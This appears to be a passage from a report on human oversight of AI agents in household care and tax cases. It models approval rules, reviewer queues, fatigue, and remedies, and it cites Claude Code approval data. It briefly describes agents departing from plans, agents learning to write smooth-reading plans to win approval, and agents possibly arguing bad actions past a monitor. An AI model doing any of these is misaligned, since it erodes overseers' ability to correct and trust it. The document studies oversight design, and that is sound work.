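For household agents, an agreed range is the best starting point, because the approver can read it and software can enforce most of it. It also needs a short list of actions that always require approval and a deadline for asking that leaves time for correction. Jenkins and colleagues suggest a similar mixture, with hard-coded gates around certain actions and flexibility elsewhere. The table shows how the four rules treat four deviations.

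| Deviation | Every deviation | Listed triggers | Agreed range | Ability to correct course | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent books Ruth's visits before paying her bills | Ask | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed | Proceed and log it |
| It accepts a third 20-minute delay to her morning visits | Ask | Proceed | Ask, if measured from the original time | Ask, if the software tracks when she takes her medicine | Ask her daughter |
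| It proposes the twelve-week contract | Ask | Ask, because of the cost | Ask | Ask, unless she can leave early | Ask her daughter and consult Ruth |
| Sam's agent proposes the default tax code | Ask | Proceed | Ask, if the range fixes how codes match | Ask before the next tax return | Send it to an accountant |

For Ruth's contract, the recovery margin helps decide when the agent should ask for approval. Suppose the first uncovered visit is at 8 a.m. on Monday 2 November, Ruth's daughter usually answers within a day, and other help takes two days to arrange. The agent then needs to ask by 8 a.m. on Friday, preferably earlier. If it waited until Sunday evening, her daughter could still refuse the contract, but Ruth might have nobody with her on Monday morning.

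In Sam's case, the value-of-review test helps decide whom to ask. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the default code is wrong, and an error would cost him £900 in penalties and corrections. Sam has a 5% chance of recognising the error, so his review would avoid an expected loss of £13.50. His time costs £5, the delay costs £10, and if the change is good, he has a 5% chance of rejecting it and losing £20. His review therefore costs £15.70, more than it saves. An accountant who charges £80, causes £20 of delay and recognises 90% of such errors would avoid an expected loss of £243 for about £100. These figures are invented too, but they show that a reviewer whose time costs sixteen times as much can be better value.

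## Whether reviewers can keep up when plans change often

The accountant who checks Sam's tax codes answers one question for one client, but some approvers decide for dozens of people. Suppose Ruth had no relatives and a court had appointed a professional guardian for her and 39 others. Each client's agent starts three plans a day, each plan changes 1.5 times on average, and the guardian needs four minutes to read a request and decide.

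| Requests that reach the guardian | Initial plans | Changes | Reviews a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every plan and every change | 120 | 180 | 300 | 20 |
| Every plan, and the 10% of changes that are material | 120 | 18 | 138 | 9.2 |
| The 20% of plans without standing approval, and material changes | 24 | 18 | 42 | 2.8 |

Sending only material changes back to the guardian removes more than half of the work, but the rest still exceeds an eight-hour day. The guardian can keep up only if standing approvals cover most of the initial plans as well.

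These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. Agents in experiments often departed from their plans, but nobody has measured how often they would do so on household tasks. If 20% of changes were material, the last row would rise to 60 reviews and four hours. A gas bill should take less than four minutes to review, and a care contract more. At ten minutes each, even 42 reviews would take seven hours.

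### How long a request waits

Let λ be the number of requests that arrive in an hour and μ the number the guardian can decide in an hour, which is 15 at four minutes each. If requests arrive at random and review times vary, with many short ones and a few long ones, the mean time from a request to a decision is:

1 / (μ − λ)

Over an eight-hour day, 42 requests come to 5.25 an hour, so a decision takes about six minutes on average. The delay grows slowly at first and then very quickly.

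| Requests an hour | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 5.25 | 6 minutes |
| 10 | 12 minutes |
| 12 | 20 minutes |
| 14 | 1 hour |
| 17.25 | No stable average, because the backlog keeps growing |

The last row shows the guardian's day with 138 requests. She falls behind by 2.25 requests an hour, which leaves 18 unanswered each evening and 90 by the end of the week.

A few long reviews can also delay everything behind them. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a more general formula from queueing theory to people who review the work of AI systems:

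W = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × s

W is the average wait before a review starts, ρ is the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews, s is the average review time, and c² measures how much review times vary. Setting c² to 1 and adding the review time to the wait gives the simpler formula. Suppose 19 of every 20 requests take the guardian two minutes and the twentieth, a care contract, takes 42 minutes. The average review time is still four minutes, but the wait before a review starts rises from about two minutes to six.

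The estimates so far are for a guardian who spends all day answering agents. If visits and court work leave her three hours for approvals, spread evenly through the day, her capacity falls to about 5.6 requests an hour and the long-run average time to a decision rises to two hours and 40 minutes. With 34 clients instead of 40, it would be 52 minutes. Limiting the number of clients may therefore help Ruth more than improving the approval screen.

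These averages leave out the hours when the guardian is away. A request sent at 6 p.m. waits until 9 a.m. the next day, or until Monday if it is sent on a Friday and she has the weekend off. If agents work around the clock, about 28 of the 42 daily requests arrive outside her working hours, and she starts each morning with nearly two hours of reviews.

### Why a busy reviewer looks less closely

The obvious way to shorten a queue is to spend less time on each request. Bartolucci and Vivo model what this does to errors. After a reviewer has spent time r on a piece of work, the chance that it still contains an undetected error is:

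p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the chance of an error before any review, κ is the reviewer's skill at checking, and p∞ is the chance of an error that no amount of reading would reveal. For Sam's tax codes, p∞ is almost as high as p₀, because he could not tell that the default code was wrong however long he looked at it. An accountant has a lower p∞ and a higher κ, so a few minutes of an accountant's time would help more than hours of his.

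Faster review can create extra work later, because missed mistakes have to be fixed. Suppose the guardian halves her review time, which cuts the load for 138 requests from 9.2 hours to 4.6. If she then misses mistakes in an extra 4% of requests, and each takes an hour to fix, corrections add 5.5 hours and bring the total to 10.1, more than before. The faster review saves time only if it lets through fewer than one extra mistake in every 30 requests.

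A reviewer who is neither tired nor careless may still cut corners, because when many requests are waiting, every minute spent on one delays all the others. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the efficient response to a growing queue is to wave through requests that look fairly safe and to spend less time on the risky ones too. They derived this result mathematically and have not tested it on real reviewers.

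Their model also assumes that reviewers later have to deal with some of the errors they missed. That may not happen in Ruth's case. If her agent books a carer who frightens her, and she cannot explain this to anyone, the mistake creates no work for her guardian. The guardian's queue gets shorter, her figures improve, and she doesn't find out that she should have read more carefully.

### How overseers work

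In interviews, people who already oversee agents described many shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents every day for work. The developers set restrictions in advance, drafted plans with the agent and reviewed finished code, but they rarely watched the agent while it worked.

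Several developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. One read the plan, objected to anything he disliked, and ignored what happened in between. This is risky because agents often depart from their plans. Others relied on tests or skimmed the agent's summary. Whenever they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

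The guardian would also have to repeat reviews. If she sends back one in four requests, whether new or revised, 42 requests would require 56 reviews and take her 3.7 hours.

Developers also trusted agents more in subjects they knew less about. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit". Sam could say the same about his tax codes. By contrast, another developer said he approved every line because colleagues relied on him in meetings to know exactly how the code worked. Having to explain a decision may encourage careful reading, but one developer's account is weak evidence for this.

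Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as a necessary response to systems that produce more than anyone can read. Twelve of the developers worked at one large technology company, and most gave agents fairly small tasks. The developers were also experts with good tools, so people who approve plans in unfamiliar subjects may struggle more.

For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six agencies about how digital projects get approval. Staff consult data protection or security units about changes such as a new project, a new kind of data or a new feature. After approval, oversight largely stops until the next such change.

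Schmitz and colleagues expect agents to produce far more events that need review, when communication between departments is already too burdensome. They propose moving responsibility to the staff who use the agents, but the officials they interviewed described those staff as overworked and short of digital skills. Some project teams scaled back their plans before showing them to the approving units, to avoid a long dispute. The interviews did not cover approval of agents' individual plans, so the extra workload is a forecast.

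### What Claude Code users do with approval requests

The largest published figures on approval are for Claude Code, whose users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off at least some approval prompts, either by using the mode that bypasses permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. Almost half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line have written a rule that allows certain commands, and many of these rules allow practically anything.

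People who approve almost every command may still be reading them. If 97% of commands are safe, approving 97% of them could be right. To check whether people were reading, Anthropic had a research vendor replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

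The testers worked in a practice environment, where a wrong answer could not damage their own projects. Some of the fall from 17% to 5% may also reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison because it was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if the true detection rate were several times higher, reviewers would still approve most dangerous commands.

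Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, against 3% of permission prompts. This supports asking people about plans rather than single actions, but rejections do not always mean that the user found a fault. A user may reject a good plan because they have changed their mind or want a different style. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people distrusted good and faulty plans at about the same rate. Plans are also less frequent than prompts, and a guardian who read 120 plans a day might begin to approve almost all of them, as developers do with prompts.

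### Whether oversight wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is a stronger claim than that people get bored. It starts from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, although the operator must take over in the hardest cases. People who approve an agent's work likewise get little practice doing it themselves. They lose track of the details, accept plausible summaries and gradually lose the skill to judge them.

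The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on user approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write plans that read smoothly instead of good plans. Users then exercise their judgement less, and their approvals become even less informative.

The evidence is uneven. The paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment. It draws on studies of automation in other fields, developers' own accounts, and interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote this paper. It also cites a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that study did not measure whether anyone became worse at checking an agent's plan.

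Fatigue within a session is best supported by evidence, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. Loss of skill over months is plausible but unproven for people who approve agents' plans. A guardian who used to phone care companies herself might no longer know what an hour of care costs after a year of clicking to approve plans. She might equally learn from seeing hundreds of quotes. Ruth's daughter doesn't have this skill yet, and the risk is that she never acquires it.

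Other evidence points away from a general decline. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same study, reports that this share rises above 40% with experience. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%, so they may be watching and stepping in rather than approving actions in advance. The high rejection rate for plans also suggests that people can still object when a request contains something to consider.

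The remedy depends on the explanation. Breaks and shorter shifts help a tired reviewer. A reviewer who has lost skill needs practice, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends reserving a share of decisions for humans to make themselves. The guardian could, for example, arrange one client's care each week without an agent. If she is rushing only because dozens of requests are waiting, a shorter queue will help more than breaks or practice.

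Planted errors can measure how well a guardian catches bad plans. The software inserts a bad plan among the real ones and cancels it if she approves it. One planted plan per working day adds four minutes of review and gives about 20 tests a month. That is enough to identify someone who catches hardly any, but a guardian who detects half of all bad plans could easily score anywhere from 6 to 14. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes, and that people may learn to do well on the measure instead of the job.

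### What each remedy gives up

The table compares seven ways of reducing the guardian's load. The savings use her invented figures.

| Remedy | Effect on her day | What it gives up | Does it protect someone who cannot complain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved alternatives in the plan | Saves 9 reviews if they cover half of the material changes | A decision made with the latest facts | Yes, if the alternatives are few and specific |
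| Standing approval | Saves 96 reviews | A human look at each plan | Yes, within narrow limits that software enforces |
| Grouped requests | May save time on each request | Quick answers | Only if she notices the bad item in the group |
| Spending caps | Let small purchases through | Control over harms that cost little | For money, up to the cap |
| Reversible defaults | Make some decisions less urgent | Better options that nobody can undo | Only if somebody notices in time |
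| Automated screening | Saves the reviews of whatever it clears | A human decision on those requests | Partly |
| Later audit | Adds 52 minutes for a 5% sample | The chance to prevent the harm | Partly, if the sample is random |

Approved alternatives save less time than they seem to, because the guardian has to read them. Nine fewer reviews save 36 minutes, but if the alternatives add a minute to each of the 24 plans the guardian still reads, the net saving is 12 minutes.

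**Standing approval** has the largest effect and is the easiest to grant carelessly. Claude Code users write broad rules for themselves, and an overloaded guardian might do something similar, such as copying one client's permissions to all 40. Old permissions can also be hard to withdraw. Only six of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. In Claude Cowork, a commercial desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw an old session's access to a folder. A standing approval should therefore expire by default. Spending half an hour on each of the 40 clients' approvals every three months would take the guardian about 20 minutes per working day.

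Grouping similar requests lets a reviewer compare them, and a strange one may stand out. But if she opens the groups every four hours, a request waits two hours on average before she sees it. The agent would have to send requests with close deadlines separately.

Spending caps are crude but dependable. A £527 limit on Ruth's monthly plan holds even when the guardian isn't paying attention, but it doesn't stop the agent from telling five companies that Ruth needs care, because telling them costs nothing.

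**Reversible defaults** help only if the reviewer sees the decision while it can still be reversed. Suppose that at 6 p.m. on Friday the agent books a new carer for 8 a.m. on Monday, and the agency charges in full for visits cancelled with less than 48 hours' notice. The guardian could cancel without charge until 8 a.m. on Saturday, but she will not see the booking until 9 a.m. on Monday, when the visit is over. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that undoing an agent's work requires a defined safe state to return to. Even if the agency refunded Ruth, she would still have had a visit from a stranger.

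Automated screening caught far more of Anthropic's planted commands than human testers did. It blocked 800 that testers approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Asking a person to look again at every command would have raised the combined detection rate by less than one percentage point.

The check is weaker at deciding whether an old approval covers a new action, which is the question that matters most for renewed approval after a material deviation. In a test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, an earlier version missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as permission. If a similar check missed 17% of the guardian's 18 daily material changes, about three a day would go ahead unseen. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for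 careful human review where the stakes are high.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get a bad action approved. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks a human. This would suit Ruth's case, because repeated trouble with one client's plan would lead to a request that the guardian could investigate.

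### When the principal cannot complain

Most of the remedies that let an agent act first rely on someone objecting later. Sam can object, but he may not know anything is wrong until the tax office writes to him. Ruth may know she disliked Monday's carer but be unable to tell anyone who could change the booking. Both are better protected by advance limits on who may enter Ruth's house or on changes to Sam's tax codes than by a right to complain.

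A later audit has to find problems without waiting for a complaint. In the lightest version of the guardian's day, 258 plans and changes go ahead without her seeing them. If she audits a random 5% of these, she checks 13 a day. If 2% of the unseen items are bad and she recognises half of the bad ones she checks, she has about a 48% chance of finding at least one in a five-day week. Her chance of catching one particular bad booking of Ruth's is only 2.5%. Auditing is therefore a good way to discover that an agent keeps making the same mistake, but it does little to protect any single client from it.

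The reviewer can improve the odds for Ruth by checking at least one item for every client each week. That uses 40 of her 65 checks and leaves 25 for risky cases. For personal care, she also needs to ask Ruth about it, or have a visitor ask, because bank records and invoices cannot show that Ruth was frightened. Even if Ruth cannot judge the contract, she may be able to say whether she wants the same carer back.

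The guardian also needs a rule for days when requests exceed her capacity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed that load, the system slows the agents down, pauses those with less important work or brings in more reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that this cap keeps each review thorough but does not stop the backlog from growing. The cap does make the choice about whose plans get reviewed visible, so people can at least examine and challenge it.

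If the guardian chooses which requests to review first, she will probably start with clients whose families telephone. Ruth, who in this version has no family, would wait longest. The software should order requests by how soon harm could occur, so that Ruth's uncovered Monday visit comes before another client's holiday booking. When the queue is full, the software should stop agents from starting new optional plans, because each new plan will bring more changes for the guardian to read.
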